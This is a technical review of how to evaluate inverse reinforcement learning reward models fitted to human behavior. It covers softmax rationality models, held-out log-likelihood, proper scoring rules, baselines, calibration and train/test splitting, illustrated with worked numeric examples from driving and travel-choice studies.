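# Held-out likelihood and posterior predictive checks for reward models fitted to human behavior

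## Rewards, rationality models and the probability of a human action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from recorded behavior. The analyst starts from demonstrations, which are sequences of a person's states and actions, and looks for a reward that would explain them. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips.

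To predict what a person will probably do, an analyst needs both a reward, which describes what the person wants, and a rationality model, an assumed rule that turns rewards into action probabilities and may include noise, bias or limits on planning. Analysts can't observe a person's true reward to compare it with the fitted one, so they often judge the reward and the rationality model together, by their predictions. One test is the held-out log-likelihood, the average log probability that the model gives to actions it was not fitted to. Another is the posterior predictive check, in which the analyst uses the fitted model's action probabilities to simulate datasets and checks whether the real dataset looks like them.

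### States, actions and weighted features

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. For a driver, the state might be the junction and the time of day, and the action might be the road taken out of the junction.

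Most of the models below take the reward to be a weighted sum of measured quantities, the reward features:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

Here each φ is a feature, such as minutes of travel or dollars of toll, and each θ is its weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights. If the fitted weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, the modeled driver will pay a dollar to save five minutes.

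Taking a road also decides which roads come next, so the driver has to look ahead. The value Q(s, a) of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of wherever it leads. For a perfect planner,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

and the planner always takes the action with the largest Q. As a model of data this breaks down at once. It gives probability zero to every other action, so a single trip by the wrong road makes the whole dataset impossible. Rawat and Rust call the problem statistical degeneracy: people in the same observed state make different choices, and the model has no way to account for it.

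### Soft choice, and one junction by hand

The common remedy is to let the probability of an action rise smoothly with its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

This is the softmax rule. The function π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available there. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choice follows value. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches the perfect planner. (Letters vary in the literature. Economists often write β for the discount factor, and many authors work with the temperature, 1/β.)

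In the most widely used version the values themselves come from the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a))

The equation differs from the perfect planner's only in replacing the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets β to 1 and shows that this soft maximum is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. Kang also shows that when γ is below 1, the equation, which defines Q in terms of itself, has exactly one solution, and that repeated substitution converges to it.

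At a junction with two roads whose values are 1 and 0, with β = 1, the exponentials are 2.718 and 1, which sum to 3.718. The better road therefore has probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731 and the other has probability 1/3.718 = 0.269. The natural logs of these probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, which differ by 1, the value difference times β. Values of 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, since only differences between values matter. The soft value of the junction is log 3.718 = 1.313, and when β is 1, the log probability of an action is its Q minus this soft value.

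### The likelihood of a demonstration

The probability of a whole trajectory multiplies the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action and the probability of each transition:

P(trajectory) = p(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the starting and transition terms do not contain the reward weights. These terms become additive constants in the log-likelihood, so the analyst can drop them. This leaves the product of the action probabilities, or the sum of their logs, which Rawat and Rust call the partial likelihood. The full likelihood keeps the transition terms, which matter if the analyst is also estimating the transitions. Suppose a driver passes the junction above three times and takes the better road twice. The likelihood is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144, and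 its log is −1.94, or about −0.65 per action. A model that gave each road a probability of 0.5 would score −0.69 per action.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the actions are independent of each other given the values, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. Habit can violate this assumption. If a driver who took the bridge yesterday is more likely to take it today, and the state does not record yesterday's route, the product is wrong even when each probability is right on average.

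The usual algorithm for maximum causal entropy IRL adjusts the weights until the model's discounted feature totals match the person's. Gleave and Toyer show that when γ is below 1, this maximizes a "discounted likelihood", in which the log probability of the action at step t is weighted by γᵗ. With γ = 0.95, the action at step 50 gets about 8% as much weight as the first. The discounted likelihood is not a normalized probability distribution. Rawat and Rust describe feature matching and maximum likelihood as equivalent without this qualification, but Gleave and Toyer's algebra supports this only at γ = 1. A model fitted by discounted feature matching may therefore score somewhat worse on late actions in an ordinary likelihood test than the same model fitted by ordinary likelihood.

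### Why β and the size of the reward are one number

If both reward weights at the junction are doubled, so that the values become 2 and 0, and β is halved to 0.5, the product of β and the value difference is still 1, and the probabilities are still 0.731 and 0.269. The same holds over long sequences of choices. When every reward doubles and β halves, doubling every Q and every V still solves the soft Bellman equation, because the factor of 2 inside the exponential cancels the halved β and the factor 1/β outside it doubles. Every βQ is unchanged, so every action probability is unchanged too.

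The data thus determine only the product βθ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the temperature to 1 and express rewards in the resulting units, which they describe as standard practice in both fields. One can instead fix the size of the weights and leave β free. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

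Behavioral data can identify the ratios between weights but not the individual weights. Suppose one driver's fitted weights are −0.2 per minute and −1 per dollar, and another's are −0.1 and −0.5. Both trade five minutes for a dollar. The first driver may care twice as much about time and money, or may choose twice as consistently, and no amount of route data can distinguish the two. For most purposes the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. They also find that even a mild error in the discount factor or transition probabilities can distort the reward badly.

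### Ordinary values or soft values

The softmax rule can take different kinds of values as input. Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It computes a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best one, and it uses the ordinary values of the perfect planner in the softmax. Skalse and Abate use the name Boltzmann-rational only for this choice, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of the demonstrator. The model assumes that a person may make a mistake in the current action but plans as if they will make none afterwards.

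Ziebart's maximum causal entropy IRL uses the soft values. The person in this model maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities at each step. Entropy, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The person therefore takes the randomness of their own future actions into account when planning, and values it positively.

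The two models can assign quite different probabilities to the same route. Suppose a left turn leads to a single road home, while a right turn leads to a second junction with three roads home. Assume all four routes are worth 1, β is 1, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting. Under ordinary values, the two turns tie, so the left route gets probability 1/2 and each right-hand route gets 1/6. Under soft values, the right turn is worth 1 + log 3 = 2.10 because it leads to three routes, and each of the four routes gets probability 1/4. Rawat and Rust consider the first result a defect of Bayesian IRL, which favors paths with fewer branches even when the total rewards are equal.

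If each right-hand road is made worse by 0.5, the driver turns left with probability 0.62 under ordinary values but only 0.35 under soft values. Under soft values, then, the driver usually turns right, which a perfect planner would avoid. Skalse and Abate also note that this can happen, but they still defend the entropy bonus. Someone choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections may sensibly take the direct one, since any mistake on the faster route could cause a delay, and the bonus roughly captures that caution. Giving credit for extra branches seems less sensible if the three roads are nearly identical. Data are needed to determine which version suits a given group of people. The two versions are the same when γ is 0, because nothing then depends on the future, and they converge as β becomes large.

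In a third formula, from Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that this formula agrees with the soft-value model when actions have deterministic outcomes, but is wrong when outcomes are random. In their example, a person can take a safe path to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads to the same reward half the time and to −100 the other half. The trajectory formula treats the lucky outcome as one the person can choose, with a penalty of log 2 (about 0.69), and with enough discounting it predicts that people will take the shortcut. Other rationality models in use include a perfect planner who makes rare, isolated errors. *Walking the Values* says that Bayesian IRL can use any of these models, since each changes only the likelihood function.

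### Unseen shocks or a taste for variety

Economists derived the soft-value formula differently, using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models the person chooses deterministically, taking the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The shock ε(a) is an additional payoff from the action that the person sees and the analyst does not. Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent across actions and dates and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution.

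Under that distribution, the probability that a given action has the largest sum of value and shock is exactly the softmax probability. If the shocks average zero, the expected value of the largest sum is exactly the log of the summed exponentials. This expected value is V(s), what the person expects to get from a state before the shocks are known. Kang derives the same two expressions using entropy. The action probabilities that maximize expected value plus entropy are the softmax probabilities, and the maximum is the log of the summed exponentials. Because both derivations put the same expressions into the same recursion, a given reward yields the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories under either. If the shocks have a nonzero average, every value shifts by the same constant and the probabilities don't change. When γ is 0, the model reduces to the multinomial logit, the standard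 model in studies of one-shot choice.

At the junction worked out above, the difference between two such shocks exceeds 1 with probability 0.269. In the economist's model, the driver therefore takes the lower-valued road on 27% of trips, because something unrecorded on those trips, perhaps an errand, outweighs the gap in value. The driver in the entropy model does so at the same rate because that model assigns value to varying the choice. In the economist's model, β is instead the inverse of the scale of the shocks, so a low β may describe a careful person with many reasons that the analyst failed to measure.

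Kang concludes that states and actions alone cannot separate the two accounts, which implies that no held-out score can either. Rawat and Rust favor the shocks because it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behavior. They mention a model by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information, but it covers only a single choice. The difference matters when someone uses the reward to judge how well off people are. The driver on the lower-valued road got what she wanted if the randomness comes from unseen payoffs, but not if it is error, as in Bayesian IRL.

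### What to ask of a fitted model

One test of the model is whether it predicts new actions better than its rivals do. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues fitted an entropy model to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a holdout sample. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a model with other features, another rationality model or a model without a reward would have predicted the same trips.

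The best of several candidate models may still fail to reproduce the data. For example, its simulated drivers may circle the block or never take the motorway, and comparing the candidates will not reveal this if they all share the fault.

The last question is whether the reward is right. Success on the other two questions does not answer it, because observationally equivalent rewards imply the same action probabilities in the observed environment and therefore get the same scores there.

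## Scoring predictions of held-out actions

To compute the held-out log-likelihood, an analyst gives the fitted model each state that the person really reached, notes the probability that the model assigned to the action the person took there, and averages the logs:

score = (1/N) Σₙ log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here N is the number of held-out actions, and the score is in nats (natural-log units) per action. The maximum score is 0, which a model reaches only if it assigns probability 1 to every action the person took. Exponentiating the score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to those actions, so −0.69 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5, and −0.36 to one of 0.7. The model predicts each action from the person's actual state at that step, so the score tests one-step predictions, not whole simulated trips.

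### Why the logarithm

Suppose a driver takes the bridge on 70% of mornings and the tunnel on the rest, and nothing in the recorded state predicts which. The right probability for the bridge is then 0.7. Accuracy, the share of actions that the model ranked first, is 70% for any model that gives the bridge a probability above 0.5, so it cannot distinguish 0.51 from 0.99. The average probability of the chosen action is a worse score because it favors overconfident models. A model that gives the bridge a probability of 1 averages 0.70, while the correct model averages only 0.58.

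Under the log score, the model with the right probability averages −0.611. A model that gives the bridge a probability of 0.9 averages −0.765, which is worse than the −0.693 of a coin flip, even though the model correctly identifies the driver's preferred road.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no probabilities have a better expected score than the true ones, and strictly proper if none even tie with them. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, count the log score among the strictly proper rules. The argument is short. If the true probabilities are q and the model's are p, the model's expected score falls short of the best possible by

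Σₐ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For two actions, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gets the same result with calculus by showing that the expected score is strictly concave in the model's probability and reaches its maximum at the true probability. Much of this theory grew out of forecasting, where the aim was to keep anyone from gaining by misreporting a belief. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) applies the same logic to fitted models, showing that their expected score is best if and only if their probabilities match the true ones.

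Waghmare and Ziegel extend the result to predictions that depend on the state. The expected score, averaged over states, is best only if the predicted probabilities are right in every state that has some chance of occurring. A held-out score therefore doesn't measure how accurate the predictions are at junctions the test drivers never reach.

### A hundred binary choices

Model A and model B each predict the same 100 choices between two actions. Model A gives the chosen action a probability of 0.8 on 85 occasions and 0.2 on the other 15. Model B gives it 0.9 on 90 occasions and 0.001 on the other 10.

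Model A: (85 × log 0.8 + 15 × log 0.2) / 100 = −0.431

Model B: (90 × log 0.9 + 10 × log 0.001) / 100 = −0.786

Model B is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, but it scores worse than a coin flip. Its ten misses account for 69 nats of its total loss of 79. Each miss adds 6.9 nats, as much as 66 correct predictions.

The Brier score, another strictly proper rule, averages the squared difference between the probability of an event and its outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and model A gets 0.130 while model B gets 0.109, which reverses the log score's ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that although the true probabilities are best under every proper rule, different rules can rank imperfect models differently, even with unlimited data. The log score suits reward models because analysts usually fit them by likelihood, so the test uses the same criterion as the fit, and because the log probabilities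 of successive actions add up to the log probability of a trip. But a handful of actions can decide the log score. The worst-predicted actions are worth checking one by one, since some may be recording errors.

### Scores for actions and scores for trips

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) compares models on taxi trips in Shanghai. It sums the log probabilities along each trip, then averages over trips. Every trip in the dataset has at least 15 road links, so these totals are many times larger than per-action scores for equally good predictions.

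Suppose the test set holds a trip of 10 actions, each with a log-likelihood of −0.2 under the model, and a trip of 40 actions, each with a log-likelihood of −0.5. The average per trip is −11. Pooling all 50 actions gives −0.44 per action, and averaging the two trips' per-action scores gives −0.35. The first two figures always rank models in the same order on a given test set, because the first is the second multiplied by the average trip length. The third can rank them differently because it gives short trips the same weight as long ones.

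Some models assign probabilities only to whole trajectories. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the exponential of a five-second trajectory's reward by the sum of the same quantity over about 30 generated alternatives. The result depends on how many alternatives the analyst generates, so for the same stretch of driving, uniform guessing scores −3.40 with 30 candidates and −5.70 with 300. If the driver's own trajectory is missing from the candidates, the ratio is not a probability and can exceed 1. The Shanghai comparison reports no log score for its models that choose among five candidate routes, because the real route might not be one of the five.

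### One best estimate or an average over the posterior

Bayesian IRL computes a posterior distribution over rewards, which can be used to predict actions in two ways. The plug-in score uses the action probabilities implied by a single best estimate of the reward. The posterior predictive score averages the action probabilities over the posterior and then takes the log. *A Unified Treatment of Predictive Model Comparison* (Betancourt, 2015) shows that either can fail because the true process may lie outside the model or the model may have fitted noise.

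Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and they give the left road probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The averaged probability is 0.6, so the score is −0.51 if the driver turns left and −0.92 if she turns right. Using only the first set gives −0.11 for a left turn and −2.30 for a right turn. Averaging therefore protects against a confident mistake about the weights, which matters most when there are few demonstrations. Averaging the two logs instead of the two probabilities gives −0.65 for a left turn, which is not the log of the model's predicted probability.

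The probability of a whole trip can be calculated in two ways. If the driver turns left at two such junctions, multiplying the averaged probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while averaging the probability of the whole trip gives (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45. The second method assumes that the driver has the same weights at both junctions, so the first left turn is evidence about the second. The first method does not use that evidence. Both are legitimate tests, but a report has to state which one it used.

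### Uniform guessing and fixed action frequencies

Log scores have no general passing threshold. Betancourt shows that a log score equals the divergence from the true process only up to an unknown constant, so a model's score is meaningful only when compared with another model's. Even the true probabilities score below zero whenever the person's behavior varies. Every report therefore needs at least two baselines.

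Uniform guessing gives every available action the same probability. It scores minus the log of the number of actions, which is −0.69 for two and −1.61 for five. If the number varies from state to state, the analyst averages these scores over the test states. The other baseline ignores the state and uses each action's frequency in the fitting data. Suppose a person does nothing at 80% of time steps and takes each of four other actions at 5%. Fixed frequencies then score −0.78. A model at −0.75 is well above uniform guessing but only 0.03 above fixed frequencies, so it has learned almost nothing about how behavior depends on the situation. Fixed frequencies would beat even model A, with a score of −0.423, if the same action made up 85 of the 100 choices above and the same proportion of the fitting data.

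Without a baseline, a published score can be nearly impossible to interpret. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2019) fitted rewards to 23 students who pumped up a simulated balloon for points and could cash out before it burst. They report test log-likelihoods of −0.89 for risk-prone participants and −1.4 for risk-averse ones, and conclude that the risk-prone are easier to predict. If these figures are per action, both are worse than a coin flip between pumping and stopping. The conclusion is doubtful in any case, because risk-prone participants pumped about 39 times per balloon and risk-averse ones about 18, which makes "pump" a safer guess for the first group. If every balloon ended in a stop, predicting each action at its group's overall frequency would score about −0.12 per action for the risk-prone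 and −0.20 for the risk-averse.

### When two scores are not comparable

Two models' scores are comparable only if the models assign probabilities to the same events. Merging "right" and "slight right" into one action makes prediction easier, since the merged action gets the sum of the two probabilities. Shorter time steps can also raise the score per action. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions, and the model gives each a log probability of −0.7. If a faster recording adds 90 steps at which she carries on as before, each with a log probability of −0.01, the score per action rises from −0.70 to −0.08, even though the model predicts her decisions no better.

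Transition probabilities also complicate scoring. The formula in Liu and colleagues multiplies them into the likelihood of each balloon. The balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128, and it burst in about 26% of trials. From these figures, the randomness of the bursts alone lowers the log-likelihood by roughly 1.4 nats per trial. Their score for all participants together is −1.36. If that is a per-trial figure computed with the true burst probabilities, burst randomness accounts for the whole score, with nothing left for uncertainty about what people chose. A score for a reward model should leave out the transition probabilities or include identical ones for every model.

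The rule for handling zero probabilities should be stated. If a model assigns zero probability to even one observed action, its whole log score is minus infinity, and software often prevents this by replacing zeros with a small floor. If 1% of actions hit the floor, a floor of 0.001 lowers the average score by 0.07 nats per action, and a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ lowers it by 0.23. That difference can exceed the gap between two serious models. The altered probabilities must also be rescaled to sum to 1. A cleaner solution is to mix a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction and estimate that share, in the same way for all models.

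Finally, an analyst may tune the rationality coefficient β for a favored model and leave a rival's β at its default. Suppose two roads differ in value by 1 and a driver takes the better one 90% of the time. With the same reward, the model scores −0.413 at β = 1 and −0.325 at the best value, β = 2.2.

### Adversarial training and calibration

Some methods produce policies that imitate people well but have very poor log scores. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish human behavior from the policy's and trains the policy to make that distinction harder. Adversarial IRL builds a reward into the classifier. Neither method directly maximizes the log probability of the human actions. If a policy never does something people do 3% of the time, the omission is hard for the classifier to detect, but each such action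 greatly lowers the log score. A policy that gives the real action a one-in-a-million chance on three choices out of ten has an average log score below −4, even if it predicts the other seven perfectly.

Outside imitation, *Flow-GAN* (2017) cites evidence that adversarially trained generative models also reach much poorer log-likelihoods than models trained by maximum likelihood, despite their high-quality samples. Lost variety is a likely cause. In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (2017), GAIL policies for a simulated walker were dramatically less diverse than policies from the method proposed there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports log-likelihoods per action of −4.42 for adversarial IRL and −0.62 for behavioral cloning on a highway driving game, although the adversarial policy's simulated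 crash rate was closer to people's. Adversarial training does not always lead to worse log probability. In the Shanghai taxi comparison, adversarial IRL beat behavioral cloning on every measure, including log probability. GAIL's log probability varied widely between training runs in that comparison, while its routes stayed reliably similar to real ones.

How much of a bad score can an analyst repair afterwards? A model is calibrated if people take an action 80% of the time when the model gives it 0.8. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition which, for the log score, reads:

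expected score = frequency baseline + discrimination − miscalibration

Discrimination is how much the model's predictions would improve on the score of fixed frequencies if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. An overconfident model may therefore score below the frequency baseline and still contain useful information.

The simplest recalibration raises every action probability to a power c, rescales the results to sum to 1, and picks the c that scores best on validation data, which the analyst has not used for fitting and will not use for the final test. A value of c below 1 moves the probabilities closer together. If the validation choices show the same pattern as the 100 choices above, the best c for model B is about 0.34. Model B's 0.9 then becomes 0.68, its 0.001 becomes 0.085, and its score rises from −0.786 to −0.593. This is better than a coin flip but still worse than model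 A, because model B is most confident where it is wrong. Changing c preserves the order of the actions in every state, so accuracy stays at 90%. It also cannot raise a probability of zero, and it adds no information about which situations differ.

For a Boltzmann-rational model, which uses ordinary values, choosing c is the same as retuning β. With soft values the two usually differ, because β also affects the values. The recalibrated policy is then generally no longer the one the fitted reward implies, and the improved score measures the reward, the rationality model and the correction together. To test the original model instead, one can refit β and solve the soft Bellman equation again.

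## Splitting demonstrations into fitting and test data

A held-out score depends on which data the analyst held out. A route model may predict the missing parts of partly observed trips well but a new driver's trips badly. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) notes that data splitting assumes observations are independent draws from one distribution. Demonstrations violate this assumption because successive actions belong to the same trip and many trips belong to the same person. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) argues that "prediction" has no definite meaning for dependent data until someone specifies how the new observation arises.

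The analyst has to decide what will be new when the model is in use and withhold it from fitting. A simple holdout splits the data once. Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds, fits the model once per fold with that fold left out, and averages the scores on the left-out folds. More folds or repetitions can't correct a split made at the wrong level. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that repeated cross-validation can give very stable estimates of the wrong quantity.

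### Single actions and whole trips

Withholding random actions tests how well a model fills gaps. If an analyst withholds 20% of time steps at random, a withheld step in the middle of a trip still has at least one adjacent step in the fitting data 96% of the time. This split suits few tasks other than reconstructing a GPS log with missing points.

Random splits of individual time steps also favor flexible models, which can use what neighboring steps share to predict the withheld ones. Suppose a driver picks one of two equally good lanes at random on each trip and stays in it for ten time steps, and the recorded state includes the exact departure time. A reward model with features for travel time and toll gives each lane probability 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.69 per action. A neural network can learn to find the fitting action with the nearest departure time and give that lane probability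 0.95. On randomly withheld steps, the nearest action comes from the same trip, so the network scores −0.05 per action. On a new trip, the nearest action comes from an unrelated trip and matches the driver's lane half the time, so the network's average score falls to −1.52.

*Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) describes a way to test on one observation at a time. For each test point, the procedure also removes the observations most correlated with it under the fitted model. However, observations stay in the fitting data if the model does not capture their dependence on the test point. The method is also for latent Gaussian models, so withholding whole trajectories is usually simpler for IRL.

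Whole-trajectory splits estimate how well a model predicts new trajectories from the same people in the same settings. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of split for arm movements. For each starting posture, the researchers fitted cost weights to 10 randomly chosen reaches by one subject and predicted that subject's other 10.

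Routes often repeat, so a test trip may largely duplicate trips in the fitting data. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) examined five public datasets of taxi trips and location check-ins. Between 43% and 72% of test trajectories shared at least half their points with training trajectories. The predictors' top five guesses included the true location at least 90% of the time on high-overlap trajectories and at most 5% of the time on unseen ones, where deep networks did worse than a simple table of how often people move from one place to another. The paper describes its splits as random, but its stated procedure sorts each user's trajectories by date and tests on the last 20%, so testing on later trips evidently doesn't remove the overlap.

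Whether overlap between fitting and test routes is a flaw depends on the purpose. Commuters repeat their routes, and a traffic forecaster needs to predict those repeated trips. But predicting them is weaker evidence that a model has learned what drivers care about, since a lookup table can predict a repeated route. Luca and colleagues propose separate scores for different degrees of overlap, which would serve both purposes.

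### New places and later dates

The analyst has to withhold entire environments to test predictions on an unfamiliar road network or task layout. Kim and colleagues did this in both of their games. The 52 participants in the pedestrian-crossing game shared 40 maps, of which 8 were withheld, and the 47 in the highway game shared 22 traffic scenarios, of which 4 were withheld. The researchers chose the withheld environments before any evaluation and balanced them against the rest on success rate and episode length. The same people supplied both fitting and test data, so the scores don't measure how well the models predict new people.

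The withheld places must also resemble the places of interest. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, prove that the ordinary holdout average can remain wrong even when validation sites become arbitrarily dense across a region. If most test junctions are downtown, the average mainly describes downtown, even if the analyst wants to know about the suburbs. Their alternative estimates the error at each target site from nearby validation sites. Their proof for this method requires a bounded loss, so it covers the log score only if the analyst sets a floor on probabilities. It also does not cover extrapolation far from the data.

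A test of forecasting should split the demonstrations by date. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, explain that leaving out one observation at a time gives overly optimistic estimates of forecasting performance, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. In leave-future-out validation, the analyst might fit the model to the first ten weeks, score its predictions for week eleven, refit with that week included, and repeat to the end of the data. The exact procedure refits the model at every step, but approximations avoid most of the refits.

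A reward model's score takes each actual state as given, so later data leak mainly through the weights. This matters little if preferences are stable. But if drivers are still discovering a new toll road, weights fitted partly to data from month six will reflect things drivers had not yet learned in month three. Features such as each road's average speed or number of drivers can also leak later data unless they are computed from the fitting period alone.

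### New people

Holding out all of a person's data tests how well a model predicts people it was not fitted to. *Centaur* (2024) presents a language-based model of human behavior in psychology experiments and uses this test to compare it with 14 cognitive and statistical models. The researchers fitted one joint set of parameters per model to all training participants, then scored each model on the held-out participants. They also tested the models on new experiments, using parameters from the most similar experiment in the training data. For example, for a two-step decision task with a story about magic carpets, they used parameters from the same kind of task with a story about spaceships.

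The reaching study also predicted one subject's movements using the weights fitted to the other. Two subjects are too few to show how much people differ in general.

Testing how well a model predicts new people in new environments requires withholding both people and environments, which uses up data quickly. With 20 people and 40 maps, there are 800 combinations. Withholding 4 people and 8 maps leaves 512 combinations for fitting and 32 for testing. The analyst can't use the other 256 for either, because each involves a test person or a test map but not both.

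### Predicting with and without a person's history

If everyone has the same weights, the model makes the same predictions for a new person as for someone whose choices it has already seen. The predictions differ in a hierarchical model, where each person's weights come from a population distribution, and in a mixture model, where the population consists of several types. An unconditional prediction, used for a new person, relies only on the population distribution, while a conditional prediction also uses the person's earlier choices. *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) leaves out whole patients to test predictions for new patients, and leaves out later measurements to test predictions for patients already under observation.

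Let w_q be the share of people of type q, with reward weights θ_q. The unconditional prediction is

P(a | s) = Σ_q w_q π(a | s, θ_q)

For the conditional prediction, the analyst replaces each share w_q with the probability that this particular person belongs to type q:

w_q × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ_q), rescaled to sum to 1 over the types

The product runs over the person's observed choices. If the distribution is continuous, the analyst draws many sets of weights from it and counts each draw in proportion to the probability it assigns to those choices. This also works for someone outside the fitting data, without refitting the model.

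Predicting a new person's choice from the population's average weights gives the wrong probability. Suppose that in a one-shot choice the value difference between the two options, multiplied by β, is 0 for half the population and 4 for the rest. The two groups choose the better option with probabilities 0.50 and 0.98, so the correct prediction for a new person is the average, 0.74. Using the average difference of 2 would give 0.88.

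*Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2026) uses an example with two equally common types of people to show how a person's past choices help predict their next one. The first type chooses the first of two options with probability 0.9, and the second type chooses it with probability 0.1. If we know nothing about a person's past choices, the predicted probability that they choose the first option is 0.5. After they choose it once, they are probably the first type, and the predicted probability that they choose it again rises to 0.82.

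A score for a withheld person can mix unconditional predictions with predictions that use the person's earlier choices. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) defines a leave-group-out score that sums the log joint probability of each withheld group's actions, integrating over that group's parameters. Hess and van Cranenburgh show that, for fixed population parameters, this kind of log joint probability is the sum of one-step log predictive probabilities, each conditional on the person's earlier choices. In their example, two choices of the first option have a joint log probability of log(0.5 × 0.82) = −0.89, while two separate unconditional predictions give −1.39. So for a person with hundreds of actions, the joint score mostly measures conditional prediction, even though the fitting data contain nothing about that person.

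### Travel choices with and without history

Hess and van Cranenburgh tested how well models predict the choices of new people and the later choices of people already in the fitting data. They used GPS records of 11,022 trips by 373 people, who chose among up to six modes of travel such as car, bus and walking. They divided the people into five folds and withheld one fold at a time, along with the last four trips of everyone in the other folds. The basic model was a multinomial logit, with one set of weights for everybody. They compared it with models including a mixed logit, in which the weights vary continuously across people.

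The mixed logit fitted the estimation data better by 986 nats. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to the mode each person chose.

| Prediction | Multinomial logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all trips, no history | 0.778 | 0.739 |
| Strangers, fourth trip, no history | 0.762 | 0.725 |
| Strangers, fourth trip, given the first three | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| Known people, last four trips, ignoring history | 0.774 | 0.735 |
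| Known people, last four trips, using earlier trips | 0.774 | 0.857 |

Average probability is not a proper score, and it exaggerates how much worse the mixed logit predicts people outside the fitting data. The gap is much smaller on the log score, where the mixed logit gets −0.450 per trip and the other model gets −0.440. These results are only modest evidence that the mixed logit is worse for new people, but strong evidence that its large advantage in fit did not carry over to them.

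The mixed logit's gain in fit has two parts. At the fitted parameters, the model gained 1,114 nats by accounting for how similar each person's choices are, and lost 128 nats when predicting each choice separately. A prediction for someone whose choices were not used in fitting cannot use the first part. That part would exist even if the model were exactly right, so the gain in fit may not carry over to new people even without overfitting.

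The loss of 128 suggests that the model is wrong. Someone who drives to work generally drives home, but the mixed logit can explain such repetition only by making tastes vary more across people. In twenty datasets simulated from a fitted mixed logit, fitting to whole sequences instead of single choices reduced the fit to single choices by an average of 34 nats. On the corresponding real data, the reduction was 242 nats. Habit is an obvious possible cause, but adding the previous choice to the model on one fold increased the reduction to 440 nats, so the cause remains unknown. Fitting the same mixed logit to single choices improved its log score for people outside the fitting data to −0.424, better than the multinomial logit's.

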